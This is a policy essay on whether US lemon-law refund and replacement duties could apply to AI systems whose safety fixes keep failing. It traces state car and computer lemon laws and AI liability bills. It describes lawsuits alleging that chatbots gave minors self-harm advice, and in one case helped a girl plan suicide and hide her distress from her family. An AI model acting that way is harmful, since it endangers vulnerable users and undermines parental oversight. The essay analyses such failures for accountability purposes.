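# Lemon-law buyback and replacement duties as a model for AI systems that repeatedly fail on safety

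## What lemon laws do and how the idea reached software

A lemon law is a US state statute that requires a car manufacturer to refund or replace a vehicle it has failed to repair after a reasonable number of attempts. Connecticut passed the first one in 1982, and every state now has one. The name comes from slang for a defective car, which Justia's *Lemon Law for Consumers* dates to the early twentieth century. These laws cover a fairly narrow situation in which the manufacturer accepts that it owes the buyer a working car but repeatedly tries and fails to supply one.

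Companies that sell AI systems can end up in much the same position. A company learns that its chatbot or driving software does something dangerous and ships a fix, but a few weeks later the behaviour returns. No lemon law requires the company to stop patching at some point and refund its customers or withdraw the system. Whether the car rule could set such a limit depends a good deal on how it works, and legislators have already tried to extend it to computers.

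### The trouble with a promise to repair

Before lemon laws, a new car's written warranty typically promised repair, and if the repair failed, the manufacturer repaired the car again. Crandall (2003), in *Do Computer Purchasers Need Lemon Aid*, examined the same kind of clause in computer warranties. Crandall read the wording to mean that a manufacturer has not broken its promise as long as it keeps making reasonable attempts at repair, however long the buyer goes without the computer.

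Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the body of contract law that all the states have adopted in some form, a buyer could "revoke acceptance" of a bad car, which meant returning it to the dealer and demanding the price back. *Lemon-Aid, Nader Style*, Time's article on a manual that the consumer advocate Ralph Nader co-wrote for owners of bad cars, advised trying this only with an attorney. The Center for Auto Safety's *Federal Lemon Law* points out that the Code doesn't define a lemon, so a court has to decide whether the company owes a refund.

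Two earlier statutes had done part of what lemon laws do. California's Song-Beverly Consumer Warranty Act of 1970 covers consumer goods generally. Under the version in the California Civil Code's *Sale Warranties* (2010), a manufacturer that cannot make goods match their warranty after a reasonable number of attempts must either replace them or refund the price, less an amount for the buyer's use. In 1975 Congress passed the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, which sets federal minimum standards for any consumer warranty that a company labels "full". Under those standards, in the text on govinfo, the federal government's publishing site, if a defect remains after a reasonable number of attempts to fix it, the company must let the consumer choose between a refund and a free replacement. The Act's definitions, in the compilation on govinfo (2020), require the replacement to be new and identical or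 reasonably equivalent.

That was already a lemon law in substance, but it had two gaps. A company could avoid these duties by labeling its warranty "limited". And neither rule gave a number for "reasonable", so a buyer who thought six repair visits were enough still had to persuade a judge. Claims under the federal Act or the Commercial Code led to "frustration, delays, expense and uncertainty", according to a 1986 law review article quoted in Central Connecticut State University's archive guide, *John J. Woodcock III Lemon Law Records*.

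Woodcock was a first-term Connecticut legislator who kept meeting such buyers in his private law practice. In 1980, dealers and manufacturers had blocked a California bill that would have gone further, which the California Department of Consumer Affairs (1989) called the state's first lemon law bill. Woodcock took a copy of it and sought support for his own bill, which Today in Connecticut History's *June 4* (2021) describes as loosely modelled on California's. His best witness was Dan Brochu, who had paid $6,500 for a 1980 Oldsmobile Omega. The electrical system failed, the transmission slipped and water pooled inside. The car spent 135 days in the shop over eighteen months, according to CT Examiner's *First-in-the-Nation Lemon Law Hits 40* (2022). Another owner flew a Cessna over the state capitol, trailing a banner about his 1982 Chevy. The governor signed Woodcock's bill on June 4, 1982.

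Connecticut added a numerical limit, requiring the manufacturer to replace the car or refund the price after four failed repair attempts. The manufacturer owed neither remedy if the defect did not impair the car's use, value or safety, or if the owner had caused it by abuse, neglect or modification.

One weakness of the statute was that buyers had to go to the manufacturer's arbitration scheme first if it met federal rules. The Better Business Bureau, which ran arbitration for General Motors under a national contract, soon faced accusations that the carmaker influenced it. In 1984 the legislature created an independent procedure inside the state's Department of Consumer Protection. According to Central Connecticut State University, automakers fought the law in court and, together with the Federal Trade Commission, tried to override the state laws with less stringent federal ones. The state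 laws survived, and Greenberg lists more than two dozen states with some form of lemon law by 1985. Crandall found that all fifty states and the District of Columbia had one by 1993.

### Five steps and one car

State lemon laws cover different vehicles for different periods, but they share a structure: a warranty, a reported nonconformity, a reasonable number of repair attempts, a refund or replacement, and enforcement by the buyer. Suppose a buyer, Ana Reyes, pays $38,000 for a new hatchback whose power steering cuts out at low speed.

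Reyes's rights start with the manufacturer's written warranty. A lemon law holds the manufacturer to that warranty, but does not guarantee her a good car. According to Justia, the law would not help her if she had knowingly bought the car "as is", with no warranty.

Next, the buyer has to report the fault while the law's coverage period is still running, and the dealer writes up a repair order. Lawyers call a failure to match the warranty a nonconformity. Lemon laws cover only serious nonconformities, usually those that substantially impair the vehicle's use, value or safety, so steering that cuts out easily qualifies but a rattling glovebox does not.

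The dealer then replaces a sensor, but the fault returns in nine days. A new steering motor lasts a month, and new wiring and a reprogrammed control unit do no better. Each visit counts as a repair attempt, whether or not the fix works. After a set number of attempts, commonly four, the law presumes that the manufacturer has had a reasonable chance to repair the car, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The days the car has spent out of service are counted separately.

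Reyes can now ask for a replacement or a buyback, in which the manufacturer takes back the hatchback and refunds the price, minus an allowance for her use of it. States differ on who chooses between the two. In California, she could turn down a replacement and insist on a refund.

If the manufacturer still refuses, Reyes has to enforce the law herself, by applying for arbitration or suing, because no inspector will open a case for her. Many state lemon laws provide for attorney's fees. Without them, few lawyers would take a dispute over a single hatchback.

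Real cases can take longer. Nathaniel Paulino leased a new Range Rover in Connecticut in July 2019, and two months later the touch-screen controls blacked out. The coolant pump failed, the collision warning system gave false alerts, and the problems kept coming back for two years. An arbitrator awarded Paulino about $6,250 plus part of the cost of an extended warranty. The state fined Jaguar Land Rover $26,500 for paying him late, CT Examiner reported. According to the same article, the Connecticut programme's refunds and replacements totalled almost $70 million over forty years, and it received 77 applications in the latest year. Those numbers are small for a whole state, though they presumably exclude buyers who settled with manufacturers before filing.

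Lemon laws differ from both recalls and product liability. In a recall, a regulator (for American cars, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration) oversees the manufacturer's duty to remedy a safety defect in every affected vehicle, including those whose owners never noticed anything wrong. Reyes's lemon claim covers only her hatchback and leaves every other car with the same steering on the road. Her claim also doesn't have to involve safety, since a defect that ruined the car's value would be enough. Product liability compensates people after an injury. If the steering cuts out and Reyes hits a wall, she can sue over her injuries even if the car had never been in for repair. Under the lemon law, the manufacturer pays because its repairs failed, even if nobody was hurt.

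### Nader's model law and the computer bills

The rule has spread a little beyond cars. California applies a version of it to wheelchairs, which counts failed repairs and requires that a temporary chair be made available. In 1985 the California assemblywoman Gloria Molina introduced a bill to protect computer buyers, after a retailer sold her an Apple Lisa for her campaign mailings and never got it to do the job. *Consumer protection laws would prevent breach of warranty*, a newspaper column whose writers had helped draft the bill, presented it as the first of its kind in the country.

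Nader, in *Lemon Laws for Computers*, made the general case. The column carries no date, but it mentions the recent antitrust victory over Microsoft, which puts it at about 2000. Nader argued that computer buyers stood where car buyers had stood before 1982. Defects were common and kept recurring, manufacturers were often uncooperative, and the standard contract shifted the risk of failure to the user. Two groups associated with Nader, Essential Information and the Consumer Project on Technology, had therefore drafted a model law that any state could adopt. It had three main terms:

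- For two years after purchase, the seller would have to correct any defect that substantially impaired the computer's use or market value.
- If the manufacturer refused to make repairs, or could not correct a substantial defect, the consumer would choose between a replacement and a refund.
- Every computer would carry a clear and conspicuous label listing the buyer's legal rights.

The first term omits safety, which is part of Connecticut's test of "use, value or safety". That was reasonable enough for a desktop machine whose worst failure was usually a lost document, but anyone adapting the model law to AI would have to restore it. Nader called for a law on both computers and software, but the terms he listed concern the computer.

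No state seems to have enacted the model law or any other computer lemon law, though several considered one. A 1999 Pennsylvania bill would have required a refund after a second ineffective repair. Industry executives told a hearing that it would raise prices and discourage technology firms. *Lemons Online (1999)*, a Pittsburgh Post-Gazette editorial, replied that carmakers had made the same claims before the state passed its auto lemon law in 1984. The Minnesota Legislature's *HF 1222*, a bill from the 2001–2002 session, comes closest to Nader's wording, with the same two-year period, the same test of "use or market value" and a written notice of rights for each buyer. New York senators introduced a Computer Lemon Law in 2009 and reintroduced it in later sessions up to 2014. The New York State Senate (2009) lists the original as never having left committee.

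Illinois came closest to enacting a computer lemon law. Its Senate passed a Computer Lemon Act by 39 votes to 14 on March 19, 2003 (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status of SB 243*, 2003), and its House passed its own version by 108 to 6 two days later (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status of HB 1624*, 2003). Neither chamber passed the other's bill, and both bills died when the session ended.

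Software was the hardest drafting problem. In 2004, when Pennsylvania was considering a second bill, Gelles's *More consumers urge Pa. House to pass 'computer lemon law'* described the case of Don DeNenno, a Pennsylvania horse trainer whose $1,200 Hewlett-Packard desktop dropped its internet connection within minutes. DeNenno called the company an estimated 40 to 50 times in a year, and each time a technician had him change a software setting and assured him that this would solve the problem. A friend eventually traced the fault to Microsoft's Windows ME operating system, which could not handle a noisy phone line. Industry representatives had objected to the committee that software, not hardware, caused the vast majority of problems. That is at least as good an argument for covering software, since a law that left it out would miss most of the failures.

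Minnesota's drafters left out software, including the operating system. Techdirt's *How Would You Write A Computer Lemon Law?* (2007) said this would probably make manufacturers quicker to blame software for everything. A later Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Computer Lemon Act* (2004), covered "any programming for a computer" and defined a nonconformity to include any malfunction that made a device "operate in a manner not intended". A manufacturer could not defend itself by blaming software it had preinstalled. To blame other software, it needed an expert who had examined the machine and could specify the exact cause and the correction. The bill never became law, but it is probably the most useful of the computer bills as a precedent for AI, because it put the burden of explaining a failure on the company best placed to explain it.

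Existing law may already have covered some software. In *High-Tech Warranty Project*, Kaner and Pels told the Federal Trade Commission in 2000 that most commentators thought the Magnuson-Moss Act applied to consumer software. They also thought it impossible to draw a stable legal line between software embedded in a product and software sold separately. In *The Future of Software Liability*, a 1999 conference talk, Kaner reported seeing drafts of software lemon laws and contrasted them with a rival proposal that would have freed vendors from nearly all accountability. He warned that wild swings between the two would throw the industry into chaos.

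### Proposals for AI

DeNenno's problem involved one company's machine running another company's program, an arrangement that is normal in AI. A *model* is the trained network. An *AI system* is the model together with the instructions, filters and software through which people use it. The *developer* builds the model, and the *deployer* offers it to users in a product. One company may be both, but a bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on somebody else's model is only a deployer. Either company can change the system without the customer doing anything. Engineers call a remote software change to a car or other device an *over-the-air update*.

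No legislature seems to have taken up a lemon law for AI models as of early December 2026. The closest proposal is a bill about cars. Whittaker (2025), in *Lawmakers Propose Lemon Law Update*, reported that two New York legislators want to extend their state's lemon law to navigation systems, lane-changing software and "driver assistance or automation software". One of them, Patrick Carroll, argued that modern repairs often address symptoms rather than root causes, which makes it harder to tell whether several repairs concern the same defect. Developers face the same difficulty when they patch chatbots. The bill would protect only car buyers. It went to a Senate committee in January 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S08430* (2025).

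Most proposals for AI itself are based on product liability. EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, promotes a model bill on the premise that chatbots are products and that their makers should answer for harm as the maker of a faulty airbag does. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to liability standards for developers and deployers* (2026) also treats AI systems as products. The European Union has already legislated. Its revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and AI, and victims need not prove fault; member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI (2026)* explains. Product liability helps people whom an AI system has already harmed.

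*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems? (2025)* suggests that something like a car recall would be desirable if a manufacturer found a dangerously high chance of a model "going rogue". An article of the EU's AI Act, quoted in *The Law of Stop (2026)*, already lets regulators order a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk. The company has at most 15 working days to comply.

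Fortnow and Kim come closest to the lemon law's starting point, the warranty. They argue that until there are AI-specific rules, companies should not be able to use take-it-or-leave-it contracts to escape the ordinary law of sales and injuries. A lemon law can only hold a company to its promises, so if a company disclaims every promise about how its AI system behaves, there is no standard for judging whether a repair has failed.

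## What counts as a qualifying defect in a car and in an AI system

### When a fault in a car qualifies

Before the number of repairs matters, a lemon-law buyer has to show that the car doesn't match its express warranty, meaning a specific promise or statement of fact about the car, and that the mismatch substantially impairs the car's use, value or safety. Under the usual new-car warranty, the manufacturer promises to repair defects in materials or workmanship for a set number of years or miles. Ana Reyes, whose hatchback kept losing its power steering, can rely on that promise even though no one made her a specific promise about steering.

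The requirement that a defect "substantially" impair the car rules out most weak claims. The Uniform Commercial Code uses the same word for buyers who want to return goods they have accepted, so courts were interpreting it well before 1982. In *Zabriskie Chevrolet v. Smith*, a 1968 New Jersey case, a new Chevrolet's transmission failed on the first drive home. The dealer replaced it with one from another car and wanted the sale to stand. The court let the buyer cancel, reasoning that people buy a new car partly for peace of mind, which such a failure destroys. A Pennsylvania court had ruled against the buyer in *Rozmus v. Thompson's Lincoln-Mercury* (1966). That new car made a thumping noise, but a mechanic could cure it by tightening the engine-mounting bolts, and the court found the defect too minor to be a substantial impairment.

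A rare fault can still be substantial. Reyes's steering might fail on only one trip in 100 and still make the car unsafe. This matters for AI systems because their worst failures are usually rare.

In most states, a manufacturer that blames a defect on the owner's abuse, neglect or unauthorised modification has to prove that it happened and that it caused the defect. If Reyes had fitted a louder stereo, the manufacturer would need to show that the stereo's wiring cut power to the steering.

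Safety carries over to AI better than the other two kinds of impairment, use and value. A monthly chatbot subscription has no resale value. Impairment of use depends on the customer. An accountant who drafts letters with a chatbot is unaffected when the same chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers, so the system would pass a test based only on the accountant's use. The test in an AI lemon law would therefore have to be whether the system is unsafe for the people it foreseeably reaches, including some who bought nothing.

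### What the customer was promised

AI developers promise their customers much less than carmakers do. The consumer terms that OpenAI and Anthropic had in force in 2025 offered their chatbots "as is", disclaimed warranties as far as the law allowed, and capped liability at the greater of $100 or the customer's recent payments. Neither company promised consumers that it would repair a dangerous behaviour or refund them if the repair failed, so a car buyer on the same terms would probably have no lemon-law claim. Business customers got somewhat more, mainly a promise to defend them against copyright claims over the system's output.

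Developers make other statements about how their systems behave, and these can be warranties even if they aren't called that. Under the Commercial Code, a seller's promise or statement of fact, but not opinion or sales talk, becomes an express warranty if it is part of the basis of the bargain, roughly the understanding on which the buyer bought.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, rules out encouraging self-harm. It would make a poor warranty because it mostly describes OpenAI's aims. A *system card*, the report that a developer publishes on a new model's tests, is more concrete. But if a developer reports that a model refused 98% of test requests for self-harm advice, that statement stays true even when the model later gives such advice to a child. It also applies only to the version tested, which the developer may replace within weeks.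 With no period attached, the test result would not count as a warranty under the Magnuson-Moss Act, which requires a written statement about performance to affirm that the product is free of defects or will meet a specified level of performance over a specified period.

Advertising is more promising, and states are already suing over it. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for making unfounded claims of safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits dispute the claim that the product is "trustworthy and reliable" and cite the app's 12+ and 13+ age classifications as part of a façade of safety. Texas has filed its own consumer-protection suit, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. These suits allege deception, but a warranty claim would rely on the same statements.

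The Vermont General Assembly's *H.792* (2026), the liability bill for developers and deployers, has a test that sorts such statements fairly well. As introduced, it would let a plaintiff sue over an untrue express warranty about a "material fact" concerning the product's safety, but not over general opinion or praise. The plaintiff would have to show that they reasonably relied on the statement and that the harm would not have happened if the statement had been true. "Trustworthy and reliable" looks like praise. An age rating is closer to a fact, and a parent who allowed the app because of it might well prove reliance, while a customer who never opened the system card could not prove reliance on anything in it.

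The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, is more generous. It defines an express warranty as any "material, positive statement, affirmation of fact, promise, or description" relating to the AI system, and does not mention reliance. The developer would be liable if the system failed to match the statement and the mismatch caused harm. The bill would also bar developers and deployers from using their terms and conditions to waive a user's rights or unreasonably limit liability for such harm. That would undo much of the effect of "as is" clauses when someone has been harmed.

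A lemon law built on this definition would give cautious developers a reason to publish fewer test results, because any published result could become a warranty. A company that says nothing about self-harm would owe less than one that tested for it and reported the results.

A statutory minimum would deal with this. The legislature, or a regulator acting for it, would list the *safety-relevant behaviours* that a covered system must get right whatever its contract says. A safety-relevant behaviour is a defined class of outputs or actions whose failure can injure someone. California's Companion Chatbot Law, which took effect in 2026, goes part of the way by requiring operators to maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. But a company can maintain a protocol that keeps failing, so a lemon-law minimum would have to cover what the system does. The California law also focuses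 on chatbots designed for social or emotional relationships (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*), although a general-purpose assistant can give a teenager the same content.

The AI LEAD Act would give such a minimum some force in injury cases. A system that violated an applicable safety statute or regulation would automatically count as defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. A court could still find a compliant system defective.

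### Whether a chatbot is a product

Even a clear promise may not help the customer if warranty law does not cover chatbots. The Magnuson-Moss Act applies to consumer products, which it defines as tangible personal property normally used for personal, family or household purposes. The software in Reyes's steering is part of a tangible car, but a chatbot that runs in a company's data centre is much harder to fit into that definition. According to Kaner and Pels, commentators thought in 2000 that the Act covered consumer software, but most of that software then came on a disk in a box.

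Product liability law defines "product" separately, but that definition has a similar history. It traditionally covered tangible goods but not services, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. In the leading AI case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had allegedly become obsessed with the company's chatbot app, Character A.I. The company argued that the app was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. On May 21, 2025, the court refused to dismiss the product liability claims. It treated Character A.I. as a product to the extent that the claims arose from "defects in the … app rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026).

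This was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the judge took the plaintiff's allegations as true. The parties later settled, so nobody had to prove a defect. Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* describes the decision as leaving the product question open. That may be slightly too cautious, since the court did answer the question for the claims before it, though its answer doesn't bind other courts.

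AI companies continue to dispute whether product liability law covers chatbots. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". In its filings there, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company argued ChatGPT can't be considered a product in three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In May 2026, in a father's suit over his son's suicide, Google told a California court that a chatbot's dynamic outputs are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

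Earlier rulings on social media support both sides. The National Law Review contrasts two from 2023. A California state court found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product", while a federal court in the same state declined to classify whole platforms and asked whether each function was a product. The second approach suits AI systems better, because an age check or a feature that ends a conversation can be defective in much the way a seat belt can, however one classifies the text the model writes.

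Several legislatures have bills that would settle the question by statute:

- **The AI LEAD Act** treats every AI system as a product. BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) shows it in committee since its introduction on September 29, 2025, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.
- **New Jersey's A5607**, which is based on EPIC's model bill, would classify chatbots as consumer products. Providers would be liable for injuries even if they had taken all reasonable care. The bill cleared its first Assembly committee on October 19, 2026, by five votes to one with one abstention, and Giella found it still before the Appropriations Committee in mid-November.
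- **Vermont's H.792**, introduced in 2026, covers generative AI and high-impact systems. Its developers would be liable only if they had failed to take reasonable care.

Congress could also displace the state bills. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that combines a duty of care for AI companies with a clause overriding state AI laws. The AI LEAD Act would instead let states adopt stronger protections. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

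None of these bills seems to require a refund or replacement when repairs to a system fail. A win for the plaintiffs in San Francisco would help families sue over injuries, but it would not create that duty or make a chatbot tangible property under the Magnuson-Moss Act. A lemon law for AI would need its own coverage clause, like the one in the Illinois computer bill that covered "any programming for a computer".

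### When two failures are the same defect

A lemon law counts attempts to repair the same defect, so somebody has to decide what "the same" means. This is fairly easy with Reyes's car. The dealer suspected a sensor, then the steering motor, then the wiring, but each time Reyes reported that the steering cut out. The defect is what the driver experiences, so the count does not restart when the dealer changes its theory about the cause.

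This is much harder with a chatbot, as one complaint shows. On November 4, 2026, lawyers sued Google on behalf of a 13-year-old girl called Emma, who had used its Gemini chatbot on a school-issued Chromebook. According to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by her lawyers, the chatbot diagnosed her with severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family. It allegedly did this for several months and never alerted her parents or the school. No court has ruled on these allegations. Suppose they are true, and that a company in Google's position receives a report, ships a fix and then receives another report about a different child.

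If the defect is defined as the answer to one prompt, it will almost never recur, because two children will hardly ever type the same words and a developer can block one sentence in an afternoon. If it is defined as "unsafe answers", self-harm advice in March and a wrong medicine dose in May would count as two failed repairs of one defect, and every large chatbot would be a lemon within weeks. New Jersey's A5607 is about this broad, with its duty to ensure that using a chatbot "does not cause injury to a user". That duty may be workable for compensating someone after an injury, but it provides no test for whether a particular repair has failed.

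As with a car, the definition of a defect in an AI system has to rest on the failure the user experiences, not its technical cause. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that even the developers of a generative system cannot explain exactly why it picks one word over another or sometimes gets things wrong. The National Law Review quotes the passage as a difficulty for plaintiffs who must show that a better design was feasible. A developer would have the same difficulty showing that this month's failure has a different cause from last month's.

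For self-harm advice to a minor, a usable definition might read:

> The system has the defect if it gives a user instructions, encouragement or planning help for suicide or self-harm, or helps the user conceal it from people who could intervene, and the user is, or reasonably appears to be, under 18. Discussing the subject, listening to the user or referring the user to help is not a failure. Two failures are the same defect if both fit this description, regardless of wording, language, conversation length, technical cause or system version.

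This wording is inferred from the car rule and does not appear in any bill. The phrase "reasonably appears" is probably the hardest to apply. A developer usually can't be certain of a user's age, but a school account, a mention of homework or a stated age is evidence, and a company should not avoid responsibility by choosing not to look at it. The second sentence guards against a bad repair. Without it, the easiest way to avoid another failure would be to make the chatbot refuse any conversation about suicide, which could leave a frightened teenager with no answer.

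The table applies the definition to a system whose developer has already shipped one fix.

| What happens after the fix | Same defect? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A 15-year-old gets the same advice by asking in Spanish | Yes | Language does not matter |
| A 14-year-old gets planning help late in a very long conversation | Yes | Length does not matter |
| The chatbot helps a 13-year-old hide injuries from a parent | Yes | Concealment is part of the class |
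| An adult gets the advice, with no sign of being under 18 | No | A separate class, which may need its own rule |
| A 16-year-old gets a dangerous medicine dose for a headache | No | Unsafe, but unrelated to self-harm |
| A pupil gets help with an essay on suicide in *Romeo and Juliet* | No failure | Discussion of the subject |

Emma's complaint would then involve at least three defects. The planning and the concealment are one, diagnosing a child with a disorder is another, and failing to alert an adult is a third, since a company would repair that by building a notification feature. Separating the planning from the concealment would give the developer a fresh set of repair attempts for what a parent would recognise as one problem. For the same reason, the developer should not write the definitions alone, and the regulator should set them before failures are reported. How often a defect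 must recur before a repair has failed is a separate question of failure rates.

This definition has a legal weakness because it concerns what the chatbot writes, and the court in *Garcia* allowed product claims over defects in the app but not over the ideas or expressions in it. AEI's *Suicides settlements and unresolved chatbot issues* argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot output, which would probably defeat most injury suits. The judge in *Garcia* was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, but a developer would surely raise the objection against a lemon law too. The law would be easier to defend where it enforced the developer's own promise, because the company would be paying for breaking its word. A mandatory minimum standard is more open to challenge, and drafters might have to write it in terms of functions, such as detecting a minor in danger and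 stopping the conversation.

### Misuse and modification

The nearest counterpart to abusing a car is *jailbreaking*, deliberately wording requests to get around a system's safeguards. Developers already cite user misuse as a defence. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, sued OpenAI over his suicide, the company argued in November 2025 that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm.

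Nobody has built a chatbot that no one can trick, so if every successful trick counted as a failed repair, a determined stranger could make any system qualify as a lemon. A carmaker can say that it never meant a hatchback for rally driving, and few owners will try it. But a chatbot's makers know that teenagers will ask it for things it is supposed to refuse, and that some will say the answer is for a story. The safeguards are largely meant to handle such requests.

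Under the AI LEAD Act's strict-liability rule, a developer is liable for a system that is unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Vermont's H.792 aims for the same result but seems to be misdrafted. Read literally, it requires the injured plaintiff to prove that the developer *did* account for foreseeable unintended uses, which would weaken the plaintiff's own case.

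Under a lemon law for AI systems, the developer could have a misuse defence if it proved that the user knowingly defeated a safeguard by a method that ordinary users in the group at risk would not find themselves. The defence would cover a user who ran a program that tries thousands of odd character strings, but not one who pretended to be writing a story. It should weaken once a trick has appeared in a failure report or spread on social media, because the developer can then foresee it. A second failure through the same trick should therefore count even if the first did not. Car law has no real equivalent, since a manufacturer that learns of one owner misusing a car in a rally does not become responsible when another owner does the same.

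Neglect matters less for AI systems than for cars. Consumers can't skip a chatbot's maintenance, because the company updates it for them. A business customer sometimes can, by staying on an old version after the developer has offered a repaired one. The developer could reasonably have a defence in that case, provided it told the customer what the new version repaired.

Modification mostly means *fine-tuning*, in which a customer trains a model further on its own examples. The AI LEAD Act would excuse a developer from strict liability only for harm "solely caused" by a substantial modification. A modification counts as substantial only if the deployer made it deliberately, the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it, and it alters the system's purpose, function, design or use. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service would struggle to meet that test because it authorises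 the practice. It would have a stronger defence if a customer deliberately removed the safety training in breach of the terms of service. The customer, as deployer, would then be liable as if it were the developer.

An earlier Vermont General Assembly bill, *H.341* (2025), used the same phrase differently. It defines a "substantial modification" as any new version or update that materially changes how a system functions or performs, including the results of retraining. This definition includes the developer's own repairs. If a lemon law used it for its modification defence, a developer could cite its last patch to avoid responsibility for the next failure, so the defence has to be limited to changes made by someone other than the developer.

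## Counting failed repairs and days out of service

California, New Jersey, Texas, Florida and New York count both failed repairs and days in the shop, but they set different limits.

### California's thresholds

California's numbers are in the Tanner Consumer Protection Act, whose text appears in *California Lemon Law Statute*. The law presumes that the manufacturer has had enough attempts if any one of these things happens within 18 months of delivery or the first 18,000 miles, whichever comes first:

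- The manufacturer or its dealers have tried at least twice to repair the same defect, and driving the car with that defect is likely to cause death or serious injury.
- They have tried at least four times to repair the same defect, however mild the danger.
- The car has been out of service for repairs for more than 30 calendar days in total, over any number of visits.

Suppose Ana Reyes lives in California, and her power steering still cuts out after her dealer has replaced a sensor and then the steering motor. If the defect is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, those two failed repairs meet the repair count. The manufacturer might argue that the steering fails only at low speed, when a driver can still turn the wheel by force. If it won that argument, Reyes would have to wait for two more repairs to fail, such as new wiring and a reprogrammed control unit.

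To rely on either repair count, the buyer must also have notified the manufacturer directly at least once. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3203. Reasonable Number of Repair Opportunities* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction, adds that the notice must be in writing. She needs to give notice only if the manufacturer clearly explained this rule in the warranty or owner's manual, and never for the 30-day threshold.

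Once Reyes has proved the visits and the notice, the manufacturer must prove that, under all the circumstances, it did not get a reasonable opportunity to repair the car. It might prove, for example, that she took the car home each time before the mechanics had finished. It can also extend the 30 days by proving that conditions beyond its control prevented the repairs. If the manufacturer has a state-certified arbitration scheme and told her about it in time, she must go through it before she can use the presumption.

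Buyers can also win without the presumption. The Judicial Council of California tells judges to ask whether the manufacturer's opportunities to repair the car were reasonable overall, which a buyer may prove in other ways. In *Krotin v. Porsche Cars North America, Inc.* (1995), the California Court of Appeal accepted repair attempts made at any time during the warranty period. So a buyer whose fourth repair fails at 19,000 miles can still bring a claim, but has to argue that four attempts were enough.

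Legislators set these thresholds by political choice. One early California bill, in a file of the California Supreme Court (2023), would have set them at three failed repairs or more than 20 days out of service. By 1998 the state's presumption covered only the first year or 12,000 miles, according to a bill summary in another exhibit from the same file.

### Four other states

The table compares California with four other states. It draws on the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Presumption of inability to correct nonconformity* (2023), the Texas Occupations Code's *Rebuttable Presumption*, the Florida Statutes' *Motor Vehicle Sales Warranties* (2025) and, for New York, Counsel Stack's *Warranties*. The figures cover ordinary cars, since some states have longer limits for motor homes.

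| State | Attempts, ordinary defect | Attempts, safety defect | Days out of service | Coverage period (whichever ends first) | Final repair opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 4 | 2 | More than 30 | 18 months or 18,000 miles | None beyond the count |
| New Jersey | 3 | 1 | 20 | 2 years or 24,000 miles | One, within 10 days of a certified letter |
| Texas | 4 | 2 | 30, leaving out days with a comparable loaner | 24 months, 24,000 miles or the end of the warranty | An opportunity to cure after written notice |
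| Florida | 3, plus a final attempt | No separate number | 30 | 24 months | One, after a registered or express letter |
| New York | 4 | No separate number | 30 | 2 years or 18,000 miles | Only if the dealer refuses to repair; the manufacturer then has 20 days to start |

New Jersey accepts a single repair attempt when a defect is likely to cause death or serious injury, and even an examination without a repair counts. But the buyer must then send a certified letter and give the manufacturer ten days to try again. The model letter in the New Jersey Division of Consumer Affairs' *New Car Lemon Law* offers "one final opportunity to repair my vehicle". In practice the manufacturer gets two chances, as in California. For an ordinary defect, the buyer can send the letter after two failed repairs, so the third attempt can apparently also serve as the final opportunity.

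Florida's final attempt brings its total to four, so New Jersey is the only one of the five states where three failed repairs can be enough for an ordinary defect. In Florida, the manufacturer has ten days to respond to the buyer's letter and another ten to finish the repair once it has the car. If it misses either deadline, the buyer no longer has to allow a final attempt.

The bigger difference is in how the states treat safety defects. In Florida and New York, the presumption requires as many failed repairs for bad brakes as for a bad air conditioner. The Texas Occupations Code sets a separate count for a "serious safety hazard", which it defines as a life-threatening malfunction that substantially impedes control of the vehicle or creates a substantial risk of fire or explosion.

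Dangerous defects should get fewer repair attempts. A mechanic often can't tell whether an intermittent fault is gone, so the owner finds out by driving the car. That is harmless if the fault is in the air conditioner but dangerous if it is in the brakes. Similarly, when a chatbot has given self-harm advice to children, its users discover whether the latest fix works, so the developer should get fewer chances to fix that defect than one that garbles spreadsheets. Deciding what evidence would show that a fix has failed is a statistical question.

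Counting days as well as attempts deals with slow repairs. If Reyes's hatchback waited three months for a part, that would count as only one attempt. Attempts still need to be counted because a dealer could make four useless repairs of an hour each without reaching a limit on days.

### The Garretts' Tesla

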